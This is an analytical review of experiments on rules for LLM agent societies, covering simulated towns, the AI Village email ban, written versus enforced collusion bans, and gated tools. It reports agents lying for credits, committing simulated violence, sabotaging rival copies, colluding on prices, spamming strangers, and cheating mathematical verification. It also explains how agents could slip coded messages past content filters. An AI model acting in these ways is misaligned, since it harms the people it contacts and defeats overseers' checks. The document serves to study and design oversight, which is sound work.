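The Claude town's 29 flags do not show that Claude was the most dishonest model. The audit counted messages, so an agent that told the same lie to five neighbours received five flags. Akkil and colleagues estimate that these flags came from about six episodes. The Claude town also ran for the full 15 days, so its 18 false pleas amount to about 1.2 a day, compared with about one a day during the Grok town's four days. The Gemini town's low count may be partly an error, because the classifier belongs to the same model family as that town's agents and may have flagged their messages less readily. Half of that town's 16 flags concerned claims that no record could confirm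 or refute.

The audit does establish that agents with no hard violations lied to their neighbours for money more than once. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days, so the town would have had a clean record on both measures in a one-week test.

The Claude town's other 11 flags are harder to judge. Its agents had passed laws that encouraged testable claims, and some of them then spread false statements as experiments to see how the population would respond. In one case, Anvil told Spark to publish a false claim on a blog or billboard. Akkil and colleagues set these flags aside because whether an openly planned experiment counts as a violation depends on the definition. This seems reasonable, although the agents who read the false claims might have objected.

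The audit also found a serious weakness in the classifier. Of its 28 deception flags in the mixed town, 12 were confirmed, seven were wrong and nine could not be checked. Some of the wrong flags were for true accusations. For example, a Gemini agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the classifier flagged this as a fabrication although the records showed it was true. A system that imposed penalties based on these flags would sometimes punish agents for reporting real offences.

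Most offers of corruption were never carried out. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, no bribe went through, and the audit confirmed only two traded votes. In one, agents exchanged votes and no credits changed hands, and in the other, the recipient rejected the deal and returned the money.

These counts are probably too low overall. The classifier received at most 300 characters of detail for each action and looked for definite falsehoods, so it would tend to miss agents that misled others by omission. Some batches also failed for technical reasons, and the program recorded every action in them as innocent, which affected up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok towns.

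### Was the violence emergent?

The violence was emergent in the sense that nobody at Emergence AI decided that Blackbox would punch Anchor, but the designers had given the agents a good deal of encouragement.

The clearest example is the passage about influence. The prompt lists several ways for an agent to restore it, including getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts and asserting "social dominance through physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)". The next sentence is "However, Physical violence is criminal." An agent low on influence is therefore told both that punching will help and that it is a crime. Punching is also one of the easiest options because it requires only a target, while a proposal needs six other supporters and a reviewing program rejects weak blog posts. According to another part of the prompt, agents lose energy and influence faster if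 they only talk and observe.

According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the logs indicate that influence had no effect in the original town and that offenders gained nothing of value from crime. If so, the promised reward was worthless, but the agents could rely only on the prompt, which presented influence as one of their basic needs.

The profiles also encouraged such behaviour. Anchor's job title was conflict mediator, but its profile began "You manufacture productive conflict" and listed physical confrontations among its methods. Blackbox's profile included advice to take what it could, and Flora's included a suggestion to use resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. These three agents committed every act in the 90-minute excerpt. What they said also closely matched their profiles. Anchor's profile described complacency as the enemy, and Anchor complained about complacency while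 punching Blackbox. Flora's profile was largely about taxes and stagnation, and so was its threat before the theft.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when they put these profiles into their smaller version of the town. Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in one experiment and 86% in another. Those runs used a later Grok model and gave crime a real reward, so the percentages may not apply to the original town. The results still suggest that one paragraph of character description can account for most of a town's crime.

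The main counterargument is that Anchor's profile does not produce violence by itself. All five towns had the same profiles and the same passage about influence, so Anchor had instructions to manufacture conflict in the Claude town too. On the first day there, Anchor proposed a law requiring public research claims to be testable, and Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents. Both proposals passed, and neither agent committed a hard violation in 15 days. Anchor's profile included proposals and billboard posts as well as physical confrontations, and the Claude agent used only the lawful methods. In the mixed town, where Anchor ran on Gemini, it committed only three of the 237 violations in the breakdown.

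The arson is also hard to attribute to the passage about influence, which does not mention it. The prompt offers no reward for burning a building, yet Flora and Mira burned dozens in the mixed town. The closest thing to encouragement is the tool's description, which reserves arson for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". That wording could suggest a role to play, but it is a much weaker incentive than the one for punching.

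The five towns kept the prompt fixed and changed the model, which showed convincingly that the model makes a difference. Finding out how much the prompt matters requires keeping the model fixed and changing the prompt, for example by running the Grok town again with "punch" and "intimidate" deleted from the list of ways to gain influence. None of the five towns tested this. The violence may have needed both a prompt that suggested it and a model that would act on the suggestion, in which case removing either condition would have prevented it.

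The prompts also differed slightly, because each included a line naming the language model the agent ran on. This may have affected the results, for instance if a model had learned from its training data what people expect of it. Removing the line would be an easy way to check.

### The objection that experimenters supply the stakes

Similar doubts apply to much of this field. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes six requirements for simulating societies with language models. One of them, called minimal control, is that agents should receive only the information and actions they need, so that collective behaviour comes from their interactions and not from the researcher's hints. An instruction breaks this principle if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour might disappear.

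Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an earlier simulation of how fake news spreads. The original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. With that instruction, 56% of agents came to believe the fake news. When Zhou and colleagues removed the instruction, the share fell to 33%. The original result therefore partly measured how well the model followed instructions.

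Zhou and colleagues could evaluate 34 published simulations in detail, and only three, including Smallville, met all six principles. Five language models acting as judges flagged 65.3% of the prompts for excessive steering. This figure is probably too high because the judges tended to misclassify ordinary personality traits as steering.

Zhou and colleagues did not examine Emergence World, but it seems to break the minimal-control principle. The town would still work without the suggestion that punching raises influence, and some of the violence might well disappear. Anchor's profile, which instructs it to seek confrontation, is a less obvious case. Zhou and colleagues want agents to have varied characters, and they object to profiles that researchers have skewed to produce a result, such as making most of a population aggressive. Anchor is only one agent in ten, though that may be enough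 to start a cycle of retaliation.

How much this weakens the results depends on the conclusion being drawn. Zhou and colleagues apply their principles most strictly to claims about human societies, whereas Akkil and colleagues are mainly interested in AI agents. Real agents will sometimes have instructions that both reward and forbid an act, such as a sales target alongside a rule against misleading customers. A prompt that tempts an agent to break a written rule is a good way to test whether the rule holds, but a poor way to find out whether agents would turn violent without the temptation.

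Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, raise a related objection about the agents' stakes. They say that an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened. Some stakes exist only because the experimenter wrote them into the prompt. Others, which they call emulated stakes, come from training on human writing and persist across situations. Experiments that supply the stakes can show that models respond to incentives, but they reveal little about what the models would care about if nobody had specified it.

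In Emergence World, influence and Anchor's mission are stakes of the first kind. The Claude agents' avoidance of violence looks more like the second, since they had the same incentives as the other agents and did not act on them. Violence can also occur with less prompting than Emergence World provided. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Masumori and Ikegami whose agents were told only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked others at rates of more than 80%. Anagnou and Salge attribute this to a survival-like stake that the models inherited from human writing about death. If they are right, some violence might occur in a town with scarce energy even with a neutral prompt.

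They also suggest running the same system many times under similar conditions to help judge whether its behaviour is "emergent". If different runs settle into different customs, each group's history is shaping the outcome. If every run ends in the same place, the cause is probably something common to all the runs, such as the structure of the situation or the agents' shared preferences. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same town produced similar overall behaviour. This makes the differences between models more believable, but it also suggests that the model and the prompt largely determined each town's character in advance, and that particular interactions between agents mattered less.

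The designers did not script the violence in these towns, but on balance they invited it by supplying the tools, a motive for some of the crimes and at least one agent with a mission to cause trouble. The models responded very differently. For a designer considering a ban, the practical lesson is to check first whether another part of the prompt recommends the act. If it does, deleting that line may work better than adding another sentence calling the act criminal, and it is easier to try than most alternatives.

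### How far the results reach

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report figures from one representative run. They acknowledge that the numbers varied between runs and make no statistical claims about which model is better. The variation could be large. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their own version three times with identical rules and no enforcement, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33, and two of the three towns lost most of their agents. Their runs lasted only three simulated days and used a different engine, so the original may have been more stable. Even so, chance could explain a difference of a few dozen crimes between two single runs, though it is a much less plausible explanation for the difference between 0 and 683.

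The models were also fairly small. Akkil and colleagues chose the "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions to reduce the cost of running ten agents with more than 120 tools for two weeks. Claude Sonnet, however, is the middle model in Anthropic's range, so the Claude town may have had an advantage in general ability as well as in behaviour. All four models are now old, and the Grok version is no longer available. Akkil and colleagues have announced a second season with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. Until there are results from such models, the five towns are better evidence of how text rules can fail than of how often current agents would break them.

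Emergence AI has a commercial interest in one of its conclusions. In the announcement, Akkil and colleagues argue that training alone cannot reliably constrain agents and that future systems will need formally verified safety architectures, which are controls mathematically proved to work as specified. Gizmodo points out that the company sells such a product. The five towns do not test that recommendation, because none had a verified control on crime to compare with the written prohibitions. The company released its prompts, profiles and action logs, though not the engine, so outside researchers can check the counts but cannot rerun the original towns.

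## Prohibitions added as text: the AI Village email ban and measured cases

The written rules in Emergence World were in place before the agents took their first turn. A prohibition added later is harder to make effective, because it has to change the behavior of agents that already have goals, memories and half-finished projects. One well-documented example is the ban on unsolicited email in the AI Village, AI Digest's long-running group of agents, which seems to have worked, at least at first. The Village is open-ended but isn't a simulation, since its agents work on the real internet and bothered real people.

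Experimental results are less encouraging. In a simulated market, a written ban on collusion made little difference on average, although it may have helped with one model and backfired with another.

### The emails

Each agent in the Village has its own computer, a Google account with Gmail, and access to a group chat. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers usually set a new goal each week and rarely intervene after that.

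Email was already a problem by November 2025. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The emails promoted a benefits eligibility checker, which the agents had built under the goal of reducing global poverty, and later a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. The one charity that answered turned them down twice, and the agents then cited it as a supporter in further emails.

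Of the other models with the same accounts, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails each, and o3 sent none. The organisers wrote about the episode as a question of honesty and did not add a rule.

On 22 December the AI Village's organizers asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. That condition should have discouraged mass mailing, but the agents mostly counted emails sent. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) gives a running total of 118 acts by Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day, with one confirmed warm reply. These figures come from a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which includes a warning about possible inaccuracies.

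One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the incident from the Village's logs. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, which reveals the author's email even if their profile hides it. Pike responded with a furious public post, and two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, wrote back to complain.

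### The ban

On 26 December, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. He put the instruction in their prompt and sent it as a message. The agents ended their email campaigns and began preparing contributions to open-source software. After 37 minutes, Binksmith extended the ban to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, and the agents stopped again.

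They spent the rest of the session writing a guide to kindness based on consent and building a web form where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form and watched their inbox for an answer, but none arrived.

In a reply to Willison, Binksmith wrote that "we probably should have made this prompt change sooner", back when the agents started emailing organisations under the poverty goal. He added that the agents were following the instruction so far.

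This is good evidence that a text rule can stop a campaign that is already under way, but the test lasted only one session of about four hours, because the kindness goal that the ban conflicted with ended the same day. The agents also learned of the complaints at around the same time. AI Digest places this on 25 December, before the ban, but quotes an agent as concluding that the complaints validate "Adam's new policy", so the agent probably read them after the ban. Either way, the agents had evidence that people disliked the emails as well as an order to stop, so it is hard to know whether the order alone would have been enough.

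Willison at first thought a prompt was a poor solution and that the organisers should have disabled the Google accounts. He changed his mind because the agents had unrestricted use of a computer, so without an instruction not to email people, an agent could open a browser and register for free webmail elsewhere.

Disabling the accounts would have blocked only one way to send email. The instruction "do not send unsolicited emails" covers every method the model recognises as email, including services the organisers have never heard of. A technical block with the same coverage would have to cut off large parts of the web, which would prevent much of the work the organisers wanted to observe. The written rule is broader but weaker than a technical block, and here the organisers would still have needed it if they had disabled the accounts.

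### What the agents did in the following months

AI Digest's published accounts do not include a count of breaches, so nobody can say how well the ban held. They do show that the organisers had to keep widening it.

In March 2026 they asked the agents to contact AI agents outside the Village. Within 30 minutes, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), the agents had opened more than 20 issues, which are public requests or reports, on other people's GitHub projects. This resembles what Binksmith had stopped in December, but it is not a clear violation, because an issue is not quite a comment or a code change, the new goal invited outreach, and it is unclear whether the GitHub ban still applied.

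The next goal to test the ban was a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, timed for the Village's first anniversary in April. The agent Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in charity. The appeal was unsolicited contact with strangers, but not by email.

Binksmith then issued a broader rule. One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), quoted it in the blog post *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* as "No unsolicited outreach to humans", and reported that it included posts on websites that had not expressed interest in them. The agent said it had cancelled a planned campaign on a site for entrepreneurs because of the rule. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that the same agent tried to post on two other sites for people, Hacker News and LessWrong, but does not say whether this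 was before or after the new rule.

Much of the promotion went to websites for AI agents, which the rule allowed. On one small blogging platform, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

In mid-April the organisers added a tool for requesting approval. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* records that a bug lost all the requests from the first day. A later post, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), reports that several agents were waiting for permission to post on Reddit, GitHub and the Effective Altruism Forum. An agent's description of its own obedience isn't strong evidence, but the requests suggest that at least some agents followed the procedure even when it delayed the fundraiser.

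The approval system is still mainly a text rule. An agent has to choose to use the tool, and if the organisers refuse a request, the agent is only "prompted not to perform the outreach", in Binksmith's words. Nothing he describes would block an agent that posted without asking.

The December rule relied on each agent to decide whether a message was unsolicited. With the tool, an agent only has to recognise that it is about to contact a person, and someone else decides whether the message is worthwhile. This is probably an improvement, because Binksmith says the agents often overestimated the value of their outreach to the recipient or did not consider it at all.

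The project has since released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could count unsolicited messages before and after each version of the rule. Those counts would be much better evidence than summaries written by language models.

### How a text rule acts on a model

A language model writes its output in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates the probability of every possible next token from all the text so far. A tool call is also a sequence of tokens, so its probability depends on the entire prompt, and adding a rule to the prompt changes that probability.

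It helps to think of this as a change in the odds. Let *p* be the probability that an agent commits the forbidden act on a given turn without the rule, and *p′* the probability with it. Then

*p′*/(1 − *p′*) = *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where *L* measures the effect of the rule. If *L* is below 1, the rule discourages the act, and if it is above 1, the rule backfires. *L* isn't a fixed property of the sentence, since the same words can have different effects on different models or next to a different goal.

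Suppose an agent would commit the act on 20% of turns, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the rule divides the odds by ten, to 1 to 40, or about 2.4% per turn. That would look excellent in a short test, but over 100 turns the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.976^100, or roughly 91%. This calculation assumes that turns are independent, but they are not, because the agent can see its earlier actions in its history. An agent that has refused several times may go on refusing, while one that has already broken the rule may treat doing so as normal.

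The rest of the prompt can make the forbidden act more likely. An agent in the Village receives the organisers' description of its situation, a reminder of the current goal, its own memory, and recent messages and actions. By Christmas Day, the agents' goal was to do as many kind acts as possible, and they were keeping tallies and announcing milestones to one another. All of this made another email more likely. After the ban, the agents began to discuss consent, and these messages also became part of the recent history. That may have strengthened the ban, although nobody tested it.

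Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrates how strongly a goal can influence a model's behavior. Researchers assigned three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at first, but they soon began to sabotage one another's work by shutting down rival processes, disabling accounts and disguising their own software. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that revoking the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless conflict that would make the system unusable.

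Anthropic does not report a rule against sabotage in this test, so it isn't an example of a text rule failing. It does show that recognising a harm is not always enough to outweigh an instruction to finish a task. Outcomes also differed greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A ban on sabotage would therefore have much less sabotage to prevent among Mythos 5 agents, and a designer who tested it only on them might credit the ban with truces they would have reached without it.

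### A written ban in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement, comparing no rule, a written ban and an enforced rule in the same environment. Two language-model agents each run a firm that can make two products. Every round, they choose how much of each to make, up to 100 units in total. The price falls as the firms' combined output rises. The agents cannot message each other, but both can see past quantities, prices and profits.

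The harm is market division, in which each firm takes one product and leaves the other to its competitor. An example with the numbers from the earlier experiment that they set out to replicate shows why this is attractive. The price of a product is

*P* = 100 − *Q*/2

where *Q* is the total quantity of it. One firm can make product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. If each firm makes its best choice given what the other is doing, it produces about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63 dollars, and each firm earns about 1,444 dollars a round.

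If they divide the market, each firm makes only its cheaper product, producing 60 units. The price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Either firm could then earn $200 more by also making 20 units of the other product, but this would reduce its competitor's profit by $600 and invite a response. Staying out of the other firm's market is a form of cooperation at the customers' expense, even though the firms never discuss it.

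Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far the firms specialised and dominated their products compared with the competitive outcome. They used three small models (Grok-4 Fast, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), first with two copies of the same model and then in mixed pairs. They ran each of the six combinations 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

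The written ban explicitly prohibited coordinating quantities, specialising in some products while ceding others, and restricting output to raise prices. It stated that these practices harm consumers and warned that the agents' decisions might be monitored. In the enforced regime, a program actually monitored the market and could issue warnings, take between 35% and 100% of a firm's profits, or suspend the firm.

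Severe collusion occurred in 50.0% of runs without a rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. The table gives the average grade without a rule and how much each kind of rule changed it:

| Firms | Grade with no rule | Change with written ban | Change with enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
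| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |

The ban's overall effect was small enough to be chance, since two groups of 90 runs would differ by this much nearly half the time even if the ban did nothing. The ban may still have reduced severe collusion, as the figures are compatible with a cut of up to about 20 percentage points, but it was far less effective than enforcement.

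The ban seems to have reduced collusion by Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The ban described market division, which may have given GPT-5 Mini the idea. But each average comes from only 15 runs, and with six combinations to compare, one or two differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

### Was the comparison fair to the ban?

The ban appeared in the same prompt as the goal it was meant to restrain. Each agent's prompt began with an instruction to maximise long-run profit and to settle on a strategy once the agent was confident that no other would earn more. The prompt then showed up to 30 rounds of results, followed by the ban and the agent's own notes on what had worked. The ban itself included an instruction to choose quantities that "maximise YOUR firm's profit". An agent that had found market division profitable therefore saw a record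 of that success alongside a ban with no consequences for breaking it.

It was also hard to tell what counted as obeying the ban, whereas an agent in the Village could easily tell whether it had sent an email. A firm with a cheaper product will make more of it even in ordinary competition, as in the split of 47 and 27 units above, and the ban did not specify how much specialisation was too much.

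The enforced regime had advantages beyond its fines. Every round, it sent each agent a notice of its current status. Notices to agents under review or penalty included instructions to diversify across products, which were far more specific than the fixed ban. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had also tuned the enforcement settings in earlier trials, discarding versions that did not reduce severe collusion, but they do not report a similar search for better wording of the ban. A fairer test of text would send the same notices without the fines. If collusion fell nearly as far, much of the benefit would come from clear and timely instructions.

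The wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the enforced rule lowered the average grade in all six combinations. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues overgeneralise when they conclude that prohibitions "do not bind under optimisation pressure", because they tested only one ban, in one kind of market, with three small models from 2025.

### Collusion without a ban

Newer models can collude as well. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods for which they all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

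Anthropic treats the price matching as collusion too. Identical prices alone would not establish this, because competing sellers with the same costs should also end up charging the same price, close to wholesale. The price level matters more, but Anthropic does not report it for the runs without communication.

The agents in this test had no reported ban to obey, so the result doesn't directly measure how well text rules work. It does suggest that such rules are hard to word. A designer who saw the private messages would naturally forbid agreements on price. That ban would clearly cover the first group, but an agent that only watches a public list and copies what it sees could reasonably conclude that it had made no agreement. A ban on charging the same price as a competitor would cover the second group but would also forbid some normal competition.

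### When words are more likely to be enough

The bans in the Village and the market had very different results, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The Village agents could stop emailing and still work on kindness by, for example, writing a guide or building a form. The firms' only goal was profit, and the ban forbade a good way of achieving it. The Village's rule also came from the people who set the goal, during the work and in response to what the agents had just done, whereas the firms received theirs as a standing notice. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is a guess.

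Some text rules hardly conflict with an agent's goal. The Village's organisers noticed that Gemini agents kept making certain mistakes with their computers, and responded by adding an instruction never to make more than one tool call in a response. Making two calls at once does not help the agent, so it gets useful information from the rule and loses nothing by following it. Binksmith does not report how often the agents comply. A rule like this would probably work better than one that forbids a profitable strategy, for the same reason that a label might have fixed the problem with Smallville's bathroom.

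At the other extreme, a goal may be impossible to reach honestly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind test in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. Their prompt required genuine proofs and warned that the checkers would detect any attempt to get around verification and award "zero credit". The newsletter's headline nonetheless calls them "cheating math agents". An agent that cannot prove a conjecture must either report failure or cheat, and a prompt that only describes what counts as success may make reporting failure look like the worse choice. Explicitly allowing agents to report that they could not solve a problem might reduce cheating more than a sterner warning would, and this would be easy to test.

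## Rules that the simulation enforces by refusing the action

The penalties in the simulated market reduced collusion far more than the written ban did, but they came after the firms had divided the market. A gate refuses an action before it takes effect, so it works even if the agent has never read the rule or disagrees with it. It guarantees that the actions it covers won't happen in future runs, but it doesn't prevent other harm. In a rebuilt version of Emergence World, no crime took place in any town where a gate covered every crime tool, yet one of those towns still lost seven of its ten agents.

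### What happens at the gate

When an agent calls a tool, the program first checks a condition, which can depend on the tool, its inputs, the agent making the call and anything in the database, such as the time or the agent's location. If the condition fails, the tool's code does not run.

The simulation refuses a theft even if the thief believes that its victim owes it money, or a neighbour has persuaded it that theft is now legal. Akkil and colleagues recommend this kind of check because they expect an instruction in the prompt to fail given enough time, drift or hostile input.

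A gate can also take earlier actions into account. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, models such checks as machines that change state in response to a program's actions. One of his examples stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The machine starts in a state that permits sending. When the program reads a file, the machine moves permanently to a second state that permits everything except sending. A town could use the same design to limit each agent to one vote per proposal or a fixed number of punches per day.

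### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee can be proved by induction. When a run starts, no forbidden call, such as a call to the theft tool, has taken effect. If none has taken effect after *n* calls, none will have after *n* + 1, because the program refuses the next call if it is forbidden, and running a permitted call does not put a forbidden one into effect. Therefore no forbidden call ever takes effect, whatever the model, the prompt or the length of the run.

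Enforcing a rule by refusing the action relies on a correct check that no call can bypass. In computer security, the absence of bypasses is called complete mediation, which *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes as a requirement to check every access to every object.

It is hard to make a system refuse every forbidden action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) points out that preventing all unauthorised acts is a negative requirement, so proving it means showing that the designers have anticipated every possible threat. When testers attacked a large number of general-purpose systems of the time, they found a way around the protections in all of them. Normal use rarely reveals such gaps because normal users seldom try forbidden things. The paper therefore recommends keeping the protection mechanism small enough to inspect line by line.

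Emergence World shows how an open-ended simulation can gain new actions after it starts. Its agents could write tools, and if the town approved a tool and its code passed review, the program made it available to everyone. A gate on `steal_compute_credits` would not cover a new tool that moved a neighbour's credits in some other way, although agents added only two tools across the five towns and neither involved theft. It would be safer to check every change to a balance and refuse any withdrawal the owner had not authorised, with exceptions for things like taxes.

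Saltzer and Schroeder also advise listing what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. If a gate has a list of forbidden tools, a harmful tool added next month will work until a designer thinks to ban it, whereas a list of permitted tools would block it until a designer allows it. Late prohibitions nearly always take the riskier form of a forbidden list, because designers write them in response to a particular act.

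### A rebuilt town with a gate

The best evidence on gates in a simulated society comes from CoordX World, a smaller version of Emergence World. Hyland-Wood and colleagues built it from the released prompts, profiles, constitution and logs. It has the same ten characters, 25 places and 39 tools, four of which are for crimes (punching, intimidating, stealing and arson). Each agent takes one turn per game hour. Because runs last only two or three game days, the researchers made everything that depends on time run five times faster, so an agent's energy falls from 100 to zero in six game hours. An agent that stays at zero for ten hours dies.

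All the agents ran on the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20. The researchers chose Grok because they regarded the original Grok town as the worst case, and they adjusted the new town in trial runs until it behaved roughly like the old one. The amount of crime without a gate therefore partly reflects their choices and isn't a good estimate of how often Grok agents would turn to crime elsewhere.

The gate uses CoordX, a system for keeping shared records without a central server. Every tool call becomes a digitally signed entry in a record, and a short document called a type contains the rules for which entries count. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) describes the language for writing these rules. The language has no recursion or user-defined functions, so every check always finishes.

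A rule in this language can depend only on what came before an entry in the record. If two agents act from the same point in the record, each action may be valid given its own past, and the rule accepts both, so a limit of one punch per day could let two through. The type can label such a conflict but can't prevent it. The ban on crime tools avoids this problem because it depends only on which tool the agent called.

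Study 1 compared seven versions of the town, with three runs of three game days each. In one version the type refused all four crime tools. Four others allowed crime up to a limit based on how often Australians are victims of each offence, with one game day counting as a year. The researchers multiplied that limit by 1, 10, 30 or 100. A town counted as collapsed if fewer than five agents were alive at the end. The first three columns of figures are averages per run.

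| Rule on crime | Crimes | Refused attempts | Agents alive at the end | Towns that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 0 | 4.0 | 2 of 3 |
| None, but every action signed | 8.7 | 0 | 4.0 | 1 of 3 |
| All crime refused | 0 | 29.0 | 5.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Refused above the Australian rate | 1.3 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Refused above 10 times the rate | 7.0 | 11.0 | 5.7 | 0 of 3 |
| Refused above 30 times the rate | 12.3 | 24.7 | 5.0 | 1 of 3 |
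| Refused above 100 times the rate | 5.3 | 0 | 4.0 | 2 of 3 |

In the three runs where the program refused all crime, it blocked 87 attempts. The towns with a limit never exceeded it, although in one the agents turned to punching after using up their allowance of intimidation. Signing every action without refusing any left crime at about the level of the ungated towns, given how much the runs varied.

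Study 2 used the same gate in five more runs, after the researchers made crime much more rewarding. A punch now gave the attacker 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and a thief could take up to 40 credits. The program refused 37 attempts, and the gated towns again had no crimes. The five ungated towns had 191 crimes.

The zeros aren't surprising, since the program couldn't run a crime tool in these towns. The eight runs mainly tested whether the researchers had implemented the check correctly, and the check blocked all 124 attempts by agents to use a crime tool. Using a single model matters little for this result because the check doesn't depend on the model.

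An agent's model and profile matter a lot for how it behaves when the program refuses an action. The prompts accurately described how each version of the town worked, yet Anchor, the conflict mediator, made 109 of the 124 refused attempts. Other models or profiles might give up sooner. The number of attempts is also not the number of crimes prevented, because an agent can repeat a refused call many times when it might have stopped after one successful punch.

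Hyland-Wood and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, because two of the three designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed its type system. They registered their hypotheses and methods before the main runs of each study, reported every run and published their code and data, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. The agents could only call tools and couldn't attack the protocol or the engine, so the studies don't test security. An outside audit is planned.

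### Who runs the gate

In the first three studies, one honest engine checked every action. The researchers acknowledge that simpler software, such as an ordinary check on each tool call and a central log, could have done the same job. Someone who owns the whole simulation probably doesn't need anything more elaborate.

Study 4 examined what happens when agents belong to organisations that don't trust one another. The researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the gate and kept the only log. While that organisation was honest, no crimes took place. The researchers then scripted it to skip the check for its own agents, erase their crimes from the log and file false reports against the others. Its agents' crimes went through, and the program punished innocent agents because of the false reports.

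The gate's code still worked for everyone else, but the operator had created a route around it, which breaks the assumption of complete mediation. The same cheating achieved nothing when each organisation ran its own check and an action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own accepted it.

These outcomes followed from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues say. The shared arrangement may also have a weakness that they did not test. If every other organisation has to accept an action, a single dishonest one can block any action by the others. In the study, the cheating organisation always applied the rules honestly to the other organisations' agents, so this never happened.

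### Why a gate cannot judge what a message means

The CoordX gate can check which tool an agent called, with what inputs, and how often the agent has called it before, but it can't detect a lie in a permitted message. An agent in CoordX World could still mislead its neighbours or organise them against someone, and the researchers did not measure how often this happened.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can fully solve this problem. They were writing about companies that want to stop chatbots from giving users harmful text, but much of the argument applies to agents that send messages to each other. They distinguish rules about form, such as a ban on certain words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for committing crimes. A program can always check whether a message contains a particular word, but checking what the message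 means is much harder.

One of their arguments concerns messages that contain programs. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, shows that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore identify harmful code correctly in every case. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but checking what real programs do is also difficult.

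Their other argument also covers short, ordinary messages. Suppose a gate permits "Lovely weather today" and forbids "Let's all vote to remove Mira". Two agents could agree on a code that swaps these two sentences and leaves all others unchanged. When the first agent sends the remark about the weather, the second understands it as the plan to remove Mira. A gate that forbids this meaning, however an agent expresses it, would have to block the remark about the weather too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted message, so without information about which code the recipient is using, the gate must permit everything or nothing.

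The proof assumes that the sender can apply any such code and that the recipient may know how to reverse it. In a town, the agents would first have to agree on the code, and a gate that examined their whole history might detect this. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover filters that combine several sources of information, but they describe another way around such filters: assembling something harmful from parts that are each acceptable. For example, a user could ask a chatbot for the separate functions of a piece of ransomware in different conversations, then put them together. This works only if the user already knows how the pieces fit.

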